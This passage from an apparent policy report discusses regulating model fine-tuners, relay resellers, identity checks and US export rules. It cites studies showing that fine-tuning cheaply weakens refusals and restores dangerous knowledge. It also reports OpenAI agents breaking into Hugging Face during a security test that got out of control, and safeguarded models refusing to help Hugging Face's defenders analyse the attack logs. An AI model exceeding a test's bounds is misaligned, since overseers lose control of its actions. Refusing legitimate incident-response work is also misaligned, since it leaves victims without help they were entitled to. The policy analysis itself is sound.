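The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much safety a company has removed, though it may be a reasonable measure of how much new ability the company has added. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempts to restore dangerous biological knowledge used about 300 million tokens on models trained with 550 billion, or roughly 0.05% of the original computing. Qi and colleagues weakened refusals with a single pass through ordinary instruction data, which would also fall far short of a third of the original computing.

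The rule also doesn't cover relays, which resell access without changing the model. A company below the threshold may still have duties under other parts of the Act if, for example, it sells a product for a use that the Act classes as high-risk. But those duties depend on what the product is for, so a vendor could weaken the refusals of an assistant sold for harmless office work without triggering them.

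### Should the law bind fine-tuning companies directly?

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung's paper on downstream developers sets out the arguments for and against regulating those who modify a model directly. The argument for direct duties is that a modifier can add a dangerous ability or damage a safeguard after the original developer has met all its obligations, so a law that covers only the original developer would miss the risk. Also, only the modifier knows what data it used and what product it built.

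The argument against imposing duties on companies that modify models is mostly practical. There are thousands of these companies, many of them small, and no regulator could examine them all. A heavy duty might stop a hospital from making harmless changes to adapt a model to its own records. Some modifiers also can't judge the risk because they lack the original developer's test results and specialists.

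Governments could instead require the original developer to limit the damage others can do, for example by restricting what customers may change. They could also clarify who is liable when a modified model causes harm, or issue voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues expect duties on original developers to be necessary, and think direct duties on modifiers may be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

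When a developer hosts fine-tuning, it can test each customised model before switching it on, so a duty to test, placed on a few developers, would cover thousands of customers. Developers can't do this once they release open weights, and placing the duty on modifiers instead would affect only those who obey the law. It could still help, because honest vendors who weaken safeguards by accident would obey it.

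A light duty would probably be enough for these vendors. They could run a standard set of dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning and report the difference. Qi and colleagues found large changes with only 330 requests. The test wouldn't catch misbehaviour that appears only in unusual contexts, but it would cost very little compared with the Act's full duties, and it would measure damage to the model's safeguards rather than the amount of computing used.

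### Measures against unapproved access

Developers, cloud providers and governments have tried or proposed several measures against the relay trade and other unapproved access. The table lists who has to comply with each measure and the evidence on it.

| Measure | Who has to comply | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | People who open accounts | The relay trade continued after Anthropic added photo ID and face checks |
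| Smaller free credits | Developers and cloud companies | Some operators rely on credits; no published before-and-after comparison |
| Shared lists of relay addresses | Providers that choose to use them | Team Cymru passed on its list; no published results |
| Duty to identify end users | Some overseas data centres since November; no equivalent US rule for resellers of model access | Too recent to judge |
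| Trusted access | Vetted customers and their staff | One known leak, through a contractor; no published audit |
| Sanctions on relay businesses | Companies that deal with the United States | Proposed for relays; a mixed record with spyware |

People sell accounts after passing the identity check, so the check is more useful if the developer repeats it when an account's behaviour changes. The seller would then have to be available again, which would raise operators' costs. However, the agents who recruit people for face checks could presumably recruit the same people again.

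Ending free credits could raise the relays' prices. If operators had to pay the full rate, they would charge more than the official price instead of less. Many hobbyists would then switch to a cheap Chinese model, but buyers who need Claude in particular would pay. Operators could also use shared subscriptions and other companies' chatbots, so developers would have to limit those too. Every cloud that sells the models would have to cut its credits at about the same time, which is awkward because clouds use credits to compete for customers.

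Sharing relay addresses is cheap and doesn't require new law, but an operator can get around a block by renting another server. Only 17 of the 304 relays whose traffic Team Cymru studied were sending requests straight to Anthropic's API, so a block there would have missed any that reached Claude through a cloud or another reseller. A shared list would be more effective if cloud companies and payment firms also used it, and if each provider reported which accounts the relays had used. It could then help providers find suppliers who sell accounts to several operators.

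Duties on clouds and authorised resellers are the most promising of these measures for closing the identity gap. Unlike relays, these companies have a reason to comply, and they can see payment details that the developer can't. A law could require them to know who their customers' customers are when the models are dangerous enough, and to answer the developer's questions within a fixed time. It wouldn't reach an operator in Beijing directly, but it could reach a company that supplies the operator's accounts. The burden would fall on small honest customers, who would have to prove who they are to one more company.

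Trusted access depends less on any of this, because the ordinary accounts in a relay's pool can't unlock exploit writing. That makes it the best protection for the most dangerous capabilities, as long as people can't bypass it through contractors or stolen credentials. It is only mildly reassuring that no other leaks have been reported, because a developer would struggle to notice a stolen credential.

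Feldman and his co-authors propose sanctions in their Lawfare article on the Beijing sellers. Sanctions deter companies that need American customers, banks or suppliers. A small relay that takes yuan through Alipay and buys accounts from strangers has little that the US Treasury could freeze. A large laboratory that rents computing abroad has more to lose, but Qian's account suggests that laboratories make up a small part of the relays' business. Sanctions might therefore reduce large distillation campaigns without affecting most of the trade. They would probably work best against companies in the middle of the chain, such as hosting companies and bulk account sellers that do business outside China, if investigators can identify them.

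### What Congress and the Commerce Department had done by December

The most important new American rule is about computing power. On 16 November BIS began requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule covers advanced chips and servers, so a company that only resells access to Claude has no duty under it. But it introduces the idea that a seller of remote access must know who is using it, which regulators could later apply to models.

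The House has passed the bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would give BIS firmer authority for the November rule. Supporters have presented the bill mainly as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips. It might also settle the argument about prompts, but that depends on whether a model on a server is itself an item under the export rules, which lawyers also dispute.

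Another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, as Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes. Companies that worry about breaking their customers' confidentiality might welcome the permission, but it wouldn't make careless companies look for misuse.

The FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced models in a civilian-led federal framework. The Center for American Progress also cites an AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt to deal with the government's power to restrict a model. Neither had become law. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the form of the new majority's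 AI policy is still unclear.

Three bills on chips and chip-making equipment were closer to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach them to the annual defence bill. Because the bills concern hardware, they would not affect resellers of model access.

Enforcement has been uneven. As of July, BIS had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, while it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The agency can evidently act within an afternoon against one cooperative American company, but its investigation of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed began in 2024, and a criminal inquiry was still under way in November 2026.

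### Who pays for tighter control

Much of the harm from the June order fell on customers outside the United States. Axios reported that losing the models had weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. The model had been on sale for only three days. It is unusual for a company to depend so heavily on such a new product, and Legion was making its case to a court, so it may have overstated the harm. But many businesses build on a single model, and the order gave them no notice.

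Lawyers now advise such businesses to keep a substitute ready. Spencer Fane suggests contracts that require suppliers to show they can switch models when a government removes one. This is sensible for each customer, but it makes the next government order less effective, because customers with a substitute will switch to it. This reaction follows from Farrell and Newman's argument about chokepoints. The substitute may well be an open-weight model, which neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department controls.

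Region rules have also affected research. The CISPA team found 187 papers that used relays, and some of the researchers presumably had no legal way to buy the model they wanted to study. If a relay gave them a different model, the mistake also affects researchers who rely on their results, including those in countries where the official service is available.

Stricter identity checks can also harm people who never use the models. These checks make people who will pass a face scan for someone else more valuable, so they are likely to increase the recruitment that Qian describes in lower-income countries. If a buyer later commits fraud in a recruit's name, the developer that required the scan bears none of the loss. Developers could at least count this harm when they compare an identity check with a cheaper measure such as smaller credits.

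Safeguards can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a security test that got out of control. When Hugging Face's defenders asked AI models to help analyse the attack logs, the models with safeguards refused, so the defenders used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

The refusals occur because logs of an attack contain the attacker's commands, and a safeguard that checks only the text can't easily distinguish evidence of an attack from a request for one. Anthropic classes incident response as benign, according to IT Brief New Zealand, but such work can still fall within the company's safety margin.

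In this case, the restriction delayed a victim during an emergency, while an attacker could have downloaded the same open-weight model without asking anyone. That weighs against access controls, but it is only one case, and nobody has counted how often this happens.

Trusted access could have prevented the problem only if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand. Anthropic aims to approve defenders within two days, which is slow for an organisation whose servers are under attack. Developers could approve hospitals, software hosts and other likely targets in advance, or keep an emergency line for granting verified defenders a few days of access. An attacker might impersonate a victim on that line, so the developer would have to call the organisation back through a contact it already knew.
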